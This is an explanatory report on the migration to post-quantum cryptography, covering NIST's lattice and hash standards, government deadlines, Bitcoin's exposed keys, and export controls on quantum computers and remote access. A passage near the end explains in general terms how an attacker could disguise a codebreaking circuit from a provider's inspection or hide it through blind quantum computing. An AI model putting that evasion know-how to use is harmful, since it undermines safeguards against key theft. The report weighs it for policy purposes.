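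Cryptographers call these methods lattice-based because the error-free results form a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the secret means finding the grid point closest to a given point that lies slightly off the grid. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this on an ordinary or quantum computer at the sizes used in practice.

A set of equations with 768 unknowns would normally need 768 × 768 = 589,824 random numbers. The standard divides them into nine blocks. Within each block, every row repeats the one before, shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the number that wraps around, so only 2,304 of the numbers are independent. This arrangement, called a structured lattice, makes the method fast and its keys small. FrodoKEM, a comparable scheme without the structure, has public keys of about 15,600 bytes, compared with 1,184 for the standard.

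### What the standards cover and what they cost

NIST invited proposals for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published three standards in August 2024. FIPS 203 covers key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on an AES key, using a lattice method called ML-KEM. FIPS 204 covers digital signatures with another lattice method, ML-DSA.

FIPS 205 covers a second signature method, SLH-DSA, whose security rests only on hashes, not lattices. In the simplest version, the signer publishes the hashes of many secret numbers and signs a message by revealing some of those numbers, chosen according to the message. Anyone can check the revealed numbers against the published hashes. Each set of secrets is safe for only one message, so SLH-DSA links an enormous number of sets in a tree.

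| Method | Job | Public key (bytes) | Signature or encrypted key (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X25519, elliptic curve | key establishment | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768, FIPS 203 | key establishment | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ECDSA P-256, elliptic curve | signatures | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44, FIPS 204 | signatures | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA-128s, FIPS 205 | signatures | 32 | 7,856 |

Regenscheid (2026), who works on the standards at NIST, describes the new methods' performance as comparable to today's and identifies size as the difficulty. ML-KEM, which is used for key establishment, adds only a little over two kilobytes to the start of a web connection. Signatures add more because a typical connection carries about five of them, along with two public keys, to prove that the website is genuine. With ML-DSA-44, these would take up nearly 15 kilobytes. Google and Cloudflare are testing a design in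 which one signature covers a large batch of websites, and each site sends only a short proof that it belongs to the batch.

### When a new method fails

In 2022 researchers broke two candidates in NIST's selection without using a quantum computer. One was SIKE, a key-establishment method that had reached the fourth round and was based on ideas cryptographers had studied for about a decade. In July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Earlier that year Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, with a weekend of computing on a laptop.

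Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on live web traffic in 2019, but combined with an elliptic curve. In such a hybrid, the computers at each end of the connection run both methods and mix the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. Anyone who recorded that traffic would still need a quantum computer to read it. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, allows hybrids but describes them as an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

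Lattices have had more scrutiny than SIKE. The most serious theoretical attack on them so far is the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026, which exploits the repeating structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers formed this year to review such claims, explains why the algorithm doesn't threaten the standards. Its running time grows surprisingly slowly as the repeating blocks get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size fixed at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either.

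That margin is enormous, but it applies only to today's version of the attack. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether it will reach the sizes in use. Anthropic also published results that strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, and so for slower schemes like FrodoKEM. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in its standards.

The advice after the announcement depended on which encryption an organisation already used. Writing for Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations already using ML-KEM to do nothing, since a rushed change would be riskier than the attack. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration in a joint statement that Chowdhary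 (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*. This advice is for anyone who still relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break.

The new attack weakens the case for today's hybrids. Their elliptic curve protects against a failure like that of SIKE, which an ordinary computer could break. It adds nothing against a quantum attack on ML-KEM, because a machine able to run that attack could also run Shor's algorithm on the curve. Protecting against both would take two post-quantum methods with different mathematical foundations, which is one of the options CIRG recommends. For signatures, agencies can already use SLH-DSA, which doesn't rely on lattices, but the only finished post-quantum standard for key establishment is a lattice method. In March 2025 NIST chose a second method, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, and expected to finish its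 standard in 2027. A government worried about lattices has more reason to speed up HQC than to delay ML-KEM.

### Why agencies prefer new mathematics to quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution offers a different defence. The sender encodes each bit of a key on a single particle of light, choosing at random between two encodings, and the receiver also chooses one of the two at random to measure each particle. Afterwards they publicly compare encodings and keep the bits where these matched. An eavesdropper who measures the particles and sends on replacements has to guess the encoding too. Half the guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess gives the receiver the wrong bit half the time, so about a quarter of the kept bits no longer match. The two sides compare a sample and throw the key away if they find too many errors.

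The attraction is that the secrecy of the key does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so no later discovery can expose it. The NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advise against relying on it, and the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies took a similar view in a joint paper in January 2024. Their main objections are practical:

- The method needs special equipment and a dedicated optical link, so it cannot protect a phone or an ordinary web connection.
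- It does not prove who is at the other end. The two sides need signatures or a shared secret for that, and people who already share a secret can use it to exchange AES keys without any quantum equipment.
- Light fades in fibre, so long routes need relay stations that hold the keys in readable form. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai, about 2,000 kilometres long, has 32 of these stations, and an intruder at any of them could read the keys.
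- Real devices depart from the theory, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to exploit the difference.

Supporters of quantum key distribution can fairly answer the second objection by pointing out that a signature used during the exchange only has to be secure at that moment, so the key stays secret even if somebody breaks the signature method ten years later. That could justify the expense for a few fixed links that carry very long-lived secrets, such as those between two government data centres. For everything else, post-quantum software is cheaper and already available.

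### What the United States requires

President Trump signed an executive order on post-quantum migration on 22 June 2026. Until then, the target for the whole federal government was 2035, set by a 2022 presidential memorandum. The Federal Register (2026) lists the order as Executive Order 14412, but the White House page first showed 14409, which some news reports still use.

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets earlier deadlines for high-value assets, which are information and systems that an agency has designated as especially important, and for high-impact systems, whose failure or compromise would do severe harm. Agencies must move both groups to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. Key establishment comes first because an eavesdropper can record encrypted data now and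 decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists, but cannot forge signatures until then.

The order reaches suppliers through procurement. The council that writes federal purchasing rules must propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. This may be the order's most far-reaching provision, because companies that sell to the government usually sell the same products to banks and hospitals. It is also uncertain, because a proposed rule must go through public comment before it binds anyone. The order adds no money and depends on what Congress provides.

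The budget office, OMB, issued its instructions two days later, although it had 90 days. It gave agencies 120 days, until 22 October, to submit a migration plan, and OMB expects the work to proceed in five phases:

1. In 2026 and 2027, agencies list the cryptography they use and assess the risks.
2. In 2027 and 2028, they run pilots and migrate some priority systems early.
3. From 2028 to 2030, they move all priority systems to post-quantum key establishment.
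4. In 2031, they replace the signatures on those systems.
5. By 2035, they finish the rest, depending on risk and on what vendors have to sell.

Agencies must also support TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, by 2 January 2030, because it has a standard way of adding a post-quantum key exchange. Systems that can't support the new methods have priority for replacement. The priority group includes systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030. That cut-off is safe for other data only if no quantum computer able to break current encryption appears before then, which is a reasonable but uncertain assumption.

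NIST's October 2026 guidance, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), lists the vulnerable standards and their replacements. NIST will deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030, meaning organisations may use them at their own risk, and will disallow them after 2035. NIST admits that the deadlines for priority systems "leave little margin" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

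National security systems, which include classified and military networks, follow a separate timetable set by the NSA. From 1 January 2027, new purchases must support a set of approved algorithms called CNSA 2.0. By the end of 2030, operators have to phase out equipment that cannot support these algorithms, which become mandatory by the end of 2031, with some exceptions. The set includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA only in their strongest versions. When it called for faster migration on 2 December, the NSA also told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. In a joint statement the same day, US cybersecurity officials wrote that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat.

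Four of the executive order's steps are due on 19 December 2026, 180 days after the signing. NIST must start a pilot migration on some of its own systems and speed up the validation of cryptographic products. The purchasing council must publish its proposed contractor rule, and the director of the NSA must report to the president on national security systems. In early December, public sources did not make clear whether officials had completed any of the four, and the NSA's report may never become public.

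Product validation is the most important of these, because agencies may normally buy only cryptographic products that have passed NIST's testing programme. The security firm Encryption Consulting estimates that validation took about 18 months as of September, when officials had not yet shortened it. At that pace, a product that entered testing in January 2027 would finish in mid-2028, leaving agencies two and a half years to buy it and install it everywhere that matters.

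Congress may add to these duties. A Senate committee's text for the annual defence bill would put the Pentagon on a faster schedule, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group.

### Other governments' timetables

In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to finish listing their cryptography and planning its replacement by 2028, migrate their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. EU member states agreed a roadmap with similar end dates in June 2025. Australia aims to finish earlier, by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list compiled for the mobile phone industry.

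| Government | First step | Most important systems | Completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US civilian agencies | plans by October 2026 | encryption by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| US national security systems | new purchases from January 2027 | old equipment out by end of 2030 | end of 2031 |
| UK | inventory and plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| EU | all member states start by end of 2026 | high-risk uses by end of 2030 | as many medium-risk uses as feasible by 2035 |
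| Australia | plan by end of 2026 | critical systems start by end of 2028 | end of 2030 |

The dates differ less than their legal force does. American agencies are under a presidential order, while the British dates are guidance and the EU roadmap is a recommendation to member states. The proposed EU Quantum Act also has provisions on encryption. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, already in force, will require manufacturers to protect data with state-of-the-art methods. Regulators could eventually read that as requiring post-quantum encryption, though the law does not name it.

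China is choosing its own algorithms. In February 2025 an institute under its State Cryptography Administration invited proposals from around the world for new public-key, hash and symmetric methods, which put China roughly where NIST was in 2016. A firm migration date means little until the institute has chosen the algorithms. The American order instructs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms. Companies that sell in both markets may therefore have to support two sets of algorithms, which makes it more valuable to build products whose algorithms can be swapped.

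Large technology firms have set themselves earlier dates than any of these governments. Cloudflare and Microsoft share Google's target of 2029, Coker reports.

### How far the replacement has got

Web encryption has changed fastest. In March 2024 post-quantum key exchange protected about 2% of connections to Cloudflare's network, and by late October 2025 it protected more than half of the traffic from human visitors. This happened because a few browser makers and cloud companies changed their default settings. Any connection with an updated program at both ends then used the new method, without users having to do anything. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, as do Signal, Apple's iMessage and the remote-login program OpenSSH.

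Cloudflare's figure makes overall progress look better than it is, because it covers only the link between the visitor and Cloudflare. The connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server often still uses elliptic-curve cryptography. The move to post-quantum signatures is much further behind. In late 2025, no website certificate that browsers accept by default used one, and a year later Ryan found only some systems using ML-DSA to sign software and certificates.

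Progress inside organisations is harder to measure. Since 2023, US civilian agencies have had to submit yearly inventories of their vulnerable cryptography, and through them have identified older systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. The inventories are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what share of systems has migrated. An inventory is difficult to complete because encryption sits deep inside purchased software, often without anyone at the agency knowing. The June order therefore tells officials to define a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the encryption inside a product. The guidance is due in March 2027, nearly a year after agencies started planning.

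The only official cost estimate for the whole US effort is from July 2024, when the White House put the cost of migrating priority civilian systems at about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The figure excludes national security systems and assumes a 2035 deadline. The shorter timetable could raise the cost, because migration is cheapest when agencies do it as part of normal equipment replacement.

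### Cryptocurrencies with exposed keys

No government can order a change to Bitcoin's signatures. Volunteers maintain the software, and a new rule takes effect only if enough of the people who run the network adopt it. Anyone who can produce a valid elliptic-curve signature for a coin can spend it, and no bank can reverse a theft. An attacker doesn't need to have recorded anything in advance, because the ledger is public.

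Many Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the public key, which a quantum computer cannot usefully reverse. The key becomes visible when the owner spends from the address, and any bitcoin left there afterwards is exposed. The earliest coins, whose records contain the key, are also exposed, as are coins held in a type of address introduced in 2021. A board at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase warned that about 7 million bitcoin in total are at risk, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*. That is about a third of all bitcoin in existence.

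Owners who still have their keys can move their coins once the network accepts a safer kind of address. One proposal would hide the public key until the coins are spent. This would end the long exposure, but a thief who could break a key within minutes could still steal the coins. Full protection needs new, larger signatures. A payment now carries about 100 bytes of key and signature, while ML-DSA-44 would need about 3,700, so the network would have to handle fewer payments or enlarge its records. Researchers at the University of Kent calculated in 2024 that moving every coin would use at least 76 days of Bitcoin's full capacity.

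None of this protects the roughly 1.7 million early coins, most of whose owners have lost their keys. In July 2025, the developer Jameson Lopp and others proposed that the network first block payments to vulnerable addresses and, about two years later, stop accepting the old signatures, which would freeze any coins still at those addresses. Opponents say this would confiscate property and break Bitcoin's central promise. Leaving the coins alone would give them to whoever builds the first capable machine, quite possibly a foreign state.

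A compromise would limit the network to one payment from the earliest addresses in each ten-minute block. If the 1.7 million coins are mostly in lots of 50, the size of the early mining rewards, a thief would need about eight months to take them all. The delay would soften the effect on the price without deciding who deserves the coins.

Ethereum can change more easily, because its developers upgrade the network regularly and the Ethereum Foundation is already working on hash-based signatures. On both networks, regulators could require the exchanges and custodians they license, which hold coins for millions of customers, to avoid reusing addresses and to move customers' coins as soon as a safe address type exists.

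### Satellites and industrial equipment

A communications satellite typically works for about 15 years, and its chips can't be replaced after launch. If a satellite launched this year verifies commands with an elliptic-curve key fixed in its hardware, it could still be in orbit in 2041. Because a satellite's owner controls both ends of the command link, it can avoid public-key methods by loading shared AES keys before launch. Owners can also require hardware that accepts new algorithms, though this takes some extra memory and computing power.

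Navigation signals are more difficult because they go to billions of receivers that cannot all share a secret. The basic civilian GPS signal carries 50 bits a second. If operators signed it with ML-DSA-44, one signature would take about six and a half minutes to send, even with nothing else on the channel, compared with about ten seconds for an elliptic-curve signature. A car that broadcast its position to other cars ten times a second would have to send about 24 kilobytes of signatures a second. Regenscheid describes both uses as significant challenges. NIST is evaluating further signature methods, some with much smaller signatures, and these two uses are among the best reasons to continue that work.

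Controllers in power stations, water works and factories often run for 20 years or more on small processors, and operators are reluctant to stop a plant for an update. Many controllers use no encryption at all, so a quantum computer would add little to what an attacker can already do. Where controllers do use encryption, operators can place a modern device in front of the old equipment to handle post-quantum encryption for outside connections, but this does not protect the network behind the device.

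The June order directs federal agencies to help the private owners of such plants draw up migration plans, but it does not require the owners to do anything. Sector regulators could go further by setting deadlines, and buyers could refuse equipment whose algorithms the manufacturer cannot update. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply security updates, normally for at least five years, a small part of a pump controller's working life.

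## Export controls and remote access to quantum computers

Many organisations will still be replacing vulnerable encryption in the 2030s. Meanwhile, governments are trying to slow down rivals who might build a codebreaking machine, mainly through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or people. Officials designed these controls for things that cross a border, but quantum computers rarely need to cross one because most customers use them over the internet.

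### What the US rule covers

The United States has controlled quantum computers since 6 September 2024 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that issues licences for dual-use exports. Its rule added these quantum items to the control list:

- complete quantum computers above certain levels of size and accuracy, and the qubit chips, control electronics and measuring devices designed for them
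- chips that work within 4.5 degrees of absolute zero, and very quiet amplifiers that pick up the faint signals from qubits
- refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than two days, and some machines that test chips in the cold
- silicon and germanium enriched in isotopes without nuclear spin, because magnetic nuclei disturb qubits made in these materials
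- software and know-how for developing or making most of these components

The entry for complete computers applies to machines that run circuits, so it doesn't cover D-Wave's annealers, whatever their size. The new software entries cover tools for building the hardware but not the programs that run on it, such as a circuit for breaking encryption keys. Older entries apply to software designed for codebreaking, but US export rules generally don't apply to published material, including a circuit that somebody has posted publicly.

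Exporters need a licence for every destination. Officials presume approval for a group of mostly allied countries, presume denial for countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and judge the rest case by case.

The rule also created an exception that lets exporters send a listed item without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The bureau keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items. *Qualms About Quantum*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the first countries to qualify were largely close allies in Western Europe. The exception gives other governments a reason to copy the American list.

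### Which machines need a licence

Under the rule, whether a complete computer needs a licence depends on its number of working physical qubits and its error rate. Larger machines need one even at higher error rates. The first two columns below come from the rule, and the third is a rough calculation of the quality of logical qubit the machine could hold.

| Working physical qubits | Needs a licence if two-qubit error is at most | Error per cycle of one logical qubit |
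| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% | 1 in 31,000 |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% | 1 in 46,000 |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% | 1 in 5,100 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% | 1 in 4,600 |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate | no limit |

The error rate is the average for two-qubit gates between neighbours. A qubit counts only if the operator can set it, run gates on it and read it out, and if the machine can connect any pair of qubits, directly or through others. The array of 6,100 atoms mentioned earlier is not a listed computer because nobody has computed with it.

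Quantinuum's Helios runs circuits, so it is the type of machine the entry covers. It has 98 qubits, which puts it in the first band, where a machine is controlled only if its error rate is 0.01% or lower. Its measured error rate is about 0.08%, so the entry doesn't control it, although other rules and sanctions could still stop a sale. With two more qubits of the same quality, Helios would be in the second band, where the limit is 0.1%, and would need a licence.

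Google's Willow, with 105 qubits and an error rate of about 0.3%, also falls outside the export controls on complete quantum computers. By their published figures, neither of the chips that produced the best error-correction results on superconducting and trapped-ion hardware needs a licence under those controls.

### What the thresholds measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that a machine with more qubits can tolerate more errors, because it has more qubits to correct them. As a test of this reasoning, the table's third column gives a logical error for each band, estimated with the rule of thumb for the surface code. Each estimate assumes the smallest machine in the band, with the highest error that still needs a licence, and the whole machine devoted to one logical qubit. With 350 qubits, the largest odd code distance that fits is 13, which uses 338. At an error of 0.3%,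 the logical error is 0.1 × 0.3⁷, or about one in 46,000 per cycle.

Across the first seven bands, the result stays between about one in 100,000 and one in 5,000. The limits are therefore set at a fairly consistent level, roughly the point at which a machine can hold one decent logical qubit, which is a sensible marker of engineering skill.

The export limits are a poor marker of danger. Google's elliptic-curve attack needs about 1,200 logical qubits for more than a billion cycles, so each qubit would have to fail less than about once in a trillion cycles. In 2024 critics pointed to the gap between the limits and the machines such an attack would need. The journalist Matt Sparkes wrote in *Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers* that governments had agreed identical limits in secret and refused to disclose the scientific reasons. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments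 around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* argued that there was no logical reason for the limits, since no machine could yet break encryption. Nguyen (2025), in a law journal, argues that beliefs about what quantum computers might one day do were decisive, whatever the technical merits of a figure like 2,000 qubits.

Nguyen's argument applies best to the top band. At 2,000 qubits the error limit disappears, so a machine needs a licence even with an error of 2%, which is too high for the surface code to work. The critics are also right that the listed machines are harmless, but the limit is set early because a government can't recall a machine after it has shipped, and a rival can learn a good deal about building a large quantum computer by taking apart a small one.

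Estimates of the qubits needed to break encryption have also fallen since officials set the limits. In September 2024 the standard attack needed 10,000 times the top band's minimum of 2,000 qubits. Google's elliptic-curve design needs 250 times that minimum, and the smallest atom-based design about five times. The lower estimates have made the top band more useful, and the list still covers every published attack because each needs a machine well above 2,000 qubits.

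The more serious problem is that the two measures, qubit count and error rate, leave out which qubits can be paired and how fast the machine runs. A 156-qubit superconducting chip with an error rate of 0.1% would need a licence, while Helios, which is slightly more accurate and can pair any two of its qubits, does not. Speed can differ a thousandfold between types of hardware. The list also has no higher tier to separate a 2,000-qubit research machine from one that could break an encryption key within an hour.

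A second threshold, based on the number of logical qubits and the number of operations a machine can complete reliably, could fill that gap. A natural place to set it would be the 512-bit Diffie–Hellman demonstration that Pappalardo's team proposed, with 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates. Officials would have to run test circuits to verify a machine's capacity, but few machines would be near the limit.

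### Foreign researchers and open science

Export law also covers know-how shared inside the country. If an engineer in Colorado shows a Chinese colleague how to make a listed amplifier, the law normally treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

Applying that rule strictly would have hurt American laboratories badly. More than half of US degrees in quantum fields go to temporary residents, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a licence requirement for staff from the restricted countries, including China and Russia, would be "devastating" to progress. The bureau exempted researchers from other countries and gave those from the restricted countries a general licence, so employers do not have to apply for each person.

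In return, employers must report every year what controlled know-how they have shared with these staff, and tell the bureau within 30 days of one leaving. The bureau can still demand an individual licence if it is concerned about someone's access. The general licence doesn't cover people on US restricted-party lists. It also excludes, among others, employees of companies headquartered in the restricted countries, according to *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024).

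Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, told Zhang that the government was keeping the status quo while it gathered information, probably to decide later whether to change it. The bureau had asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the general licence. Carl Williams, a consultant who used to work at NIST, welcomed the alignment with allies but warned that reporting would be expensive for start-ups, which, unlike large firms, would have to hire lawyers.

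University research has a broader exclusion that predates the quantum rule. US export rules do not apply to know-how from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A professor can therefore teach a Chinese doctoral student a new way to make qubits if the group plans to publish it.

The exclusion does not cover equipment, so a university still needs a licence to send a listed refrigerator to Beijing. It also does not cover confidential know-how that a company shares with a laboratory, such as how it makes its chips. Many quantum groups work closely with companies, and the boundary between open and controlled research is hardest to find in these collaborations.

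### Why allies wrote their own lists

Governments would normally have agreed such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that maintains common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Members adopt changes by consensus and then put them into national law. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, which summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reports that Russia, a member, has obstructed updates since 2022, so Western governments built matching but legally separate lists.

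Britain, Canada, France and Spain were among the first to impose export controls on quantum computers. The law firm Orrick, in *U.S. Joins Allies to Impose Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024), also names Australia, Germany, Italy and Japan as countries whose recent controls align with the American ones. Nguyen adds Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, and reports similar restrictions in South Korea.

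Parallel lists have let governments act without Russia's consent, and the United States still has a legal duty to seek a multilateral listing. But no joint body interprets the rules, so Dutch and Canadian officials could read "working qubit" differently, and a company that exports from both countries would have to comply with both interpretations. Because the talks were secret, researchers also could not challenge the limits before they became law. *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*, a survey of scholarship in The Regulatory Review, includes warnings that broad national-security claims have weak support in international law in peacetime and could fragment research networks. Other scholars in the survey would prefer that European countries build coalitions and invest in their own capacity before the whole bloc adopts common rules.

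### The EU list and the industry's complaint

On 8 September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's common dual-use list to include quantum computers, chips and amplifiers that work near absolute zero, large refrigerators and cold-testing equipment. The update took effect that November. Until then, controls on these items depended on each member state's national list, so a company could face different rules in Spain and Austria.

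The common list also lets exporters use the EU's general licences, which do not require an application for each sale. The most useful is EU001. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, it covers most items on the list, including the new ones, for exports to the United States, the UK, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland.

South Korea is not in that group. In October 2026 the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) asked the EU to add it and to speed up all licensing. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, points out that the consortium's paper contains no data on how long licences take.

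Adding South Korea is reasonable on the same logic as the American exception, because the country already has similar controls, and the EU could do it without data on licensing delays. The case for faster licensing, however, depends on facts that QuIC could collect from its members, such as the number of applications, the typical wait and the number of sales lost. Without these facts, nobody can tell whether the problem is the rules, understaffed licensing offices or incomplete applications.

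### What the controls have done so far

There is little direct evidence on whether the controls have slowed China. The commentator Lenahan writes in *Quantum's Pace and Global Controls* that China has responded by building domestic supply chains faster, and concludes that controls cause short-term friction without necessarily stopping progress. Chinese companies now make refrigerators for quantum computers. In March 2025 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China published results from a 105-qubit superconducting chip with a two-qubit error rate of about 0.4%, close to Willow's. The US had restricted exports to the university in May 2024.

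One chip is weak evidence of whether the controls work. The team had probably bought much of its equipment years earlier, and controls on refrigerators and amplifiers should matter most when a laboratory tries to grow from a hundred qubits to many thousands. China can also build its own computers, so a limit on selling it finished ones does it little harm, and any effect the controls have will come from restricting components.

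The best argument for export controls on components is that few firms make them. The Quantum Insider reports that Europe has fewer leading quantum computer makers than the United States but a disproportionate share of the enabling technology, and that governments are concentrating on such points in the supply chain. *Europe's quantum edge depends on staying connected* (Dugo and Sisto, 2026) gives examples: the American firm Rigetti cools its chips with refrigerators from Finland's Bluefors, QuantWare in Delft makes chips for other builders, and Germany's TOPTICA makes the lasers that control individual atoms.

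The same concentration makes controls costly for Europe. These suppliers are small and sell to a young industry with few customers, so losing the Chinese market hurts them more than it would hurt a large chipmaker. If China then develops its own refrigerators, the suppliers will also face a new competitor. But the exceptions for allies let them keep selling to their largest Western customers. No public figures on lost sales or refused licences make it possible to weigh the losses against the sales they keep.

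As written, the US rule restricts open research less than critics feared. Kate Timmerman, who runs the Chicago Quantum Exchange, told Zhang that officials had focused the rule so that it would not hold up research within the country or with foreign partners. This protection depends on the exemption for foreign staff, which the bureau can withdraw.

### Renting a machine instead of buying one

A Chinese laboratory that cannot import a listed quantum computer may still be able to run programs on one remotely. The Commerce Department has long held that renting out computing time is not in itself an export, because only the results leave the provider's building. The 2024 rule likewise controls the machine, its parts and the know-how to build them, but adds no licence requirement for running a program from abroad.

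Some existing rules limit remote use. Sanctions forbid American companies to provide most services to Iran, North Korea and listed individuals elsewhere. Americans also need a licence before they knowingly support the military intelligence services of China, Russia and some other countries, even if no listed goods are involved. A provider that knowingly broke codes for Chinese military intelligence without a licence would therefore already be violating the law, but one that never asked who its customer was might not be.

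In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers of large quantum computers could start with similar checks, which would cost little because there will be few machines and few customers able to use them. A provider could check who owns the customer, ask what the calculation is for, and require a longer review before a new customer runs a large job.

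A provider would notice some attacks much more easily than others. Gidney's attack on an RSA-2048 key would occupy a million-qubit machine for about five days and, at the $7,000 an hour that Koh's team assumed, cost more than $800,000. Google's attack on an elliptic-curve key would take 23 minutes and cost less than $3,000, and a thief could pass it off as a small chemistry job.

### Inspecting the program

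Providers can also look at what customers submit. A program for a quantum computer is a list of operations that the provider's software has to translate into control signals, so by default the provider can read it. An attack has to contain information about its target. In Google's elliptic-curve attack, the machine repeatedly looks up points in tables precomputed from the victim's public key. An inspector could test whether the numbers in a table satisfy the equation of a curve used for encryption.

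A competent attacker could get round this by using simple algebra to replace the standard curve with an equivalent one that has different numbers, or by scrambling a table with random masks that the circuit later removes. Inspectors cannot have a perfect test, because even quantum computers probably cannot efficiently decide, in general, whether two quantum circuits do the same thing. They also can't identify an attack by its size or its use of lookup tables, because large chemistry programs use similar numbers of gates and also look up numbers in tables.

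Inspection would still stop the hacker Aaronson worried about, who copies a published circuit. For stronger protection, providers could run large jobs only if the customer describes the molecule or material and lets the provider's software build the circuit. Honest customers would lose some freedom to design their own methods, and drug companies would have to show the provider which molecules they were studying.

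### How a customer could hide the program

Blind quantum computing would let a customer use a machine without the operator learning what it computes. Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi published the best-known method in 2009. It uses a style of quantum computing in which the operator links many qubits into a standard grid and then measures them one after another. The program consists of the angles of these measurements.

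1. The customer prepares single qubits, each with a secret angle chosen at random from the eight multiples of 45°, and sends them to the operator, usually as particles of light.
2. The operator links them into the grid, which looks the same for every program of that size.
3. For each qubit, the customer adds the secret angle to the angle the program needs, adds a further 180° half the time, and sends only the total.
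4. The operator measures at that angle and returns the result. If the customer had added the 180°, the customer reverses the result.

Suppose the program needs 90° and the secret angle is 45°, so the customer asks for 135°. The customer would make the same request if the program needed 0° and the secret angle were 135°, and any other angle the program might need also has a secret angle that leads to 135°. Because every secret angle is equally likely, the operator can't work out from the request which angle the program needs. The operator learns only the size of the grid, which limits how long the program can be.

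A customer who could hide a computation from the quantum computer's operator would defeat any inspection of the program. For now, the method is far from useful for an attack. A group in Vienna demonstrated it in 2012 with four qubits made of light, and a team at Oxford ran a version in 2024 with trapped ions and an optical link. The customer needs a quantum connection to the machine and has to send at least one qubit for every gate it wants to hide. At a thousand usable qubits a second, sending just one for each of the 90 million Toffoli gates in Google's attack would take about 25 hours. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed that a customer with only an ordinary computer could also hide a computation by using lattice encryption, but this would enormously increase the quantum computer's work.

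Regulators don't need to ban blind computing, which has legitimate uses. A drug company, for example, might want it to keep its molecules secret. The operator has to build the quantum link and agree to run the protocol, so it can refuse to offer blind computing for large jobs to customers it has not vetted. Checking customers is a more reliable safeguard than checking programs, because blind computing hides the program but the operator still knows who is paying.

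### Two precedents from AI

The US government has already extended export controls to remote use of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

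The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presented its rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. But legally the rule is still a control on shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes it as an end-use control, meaning that the need for a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the chips.

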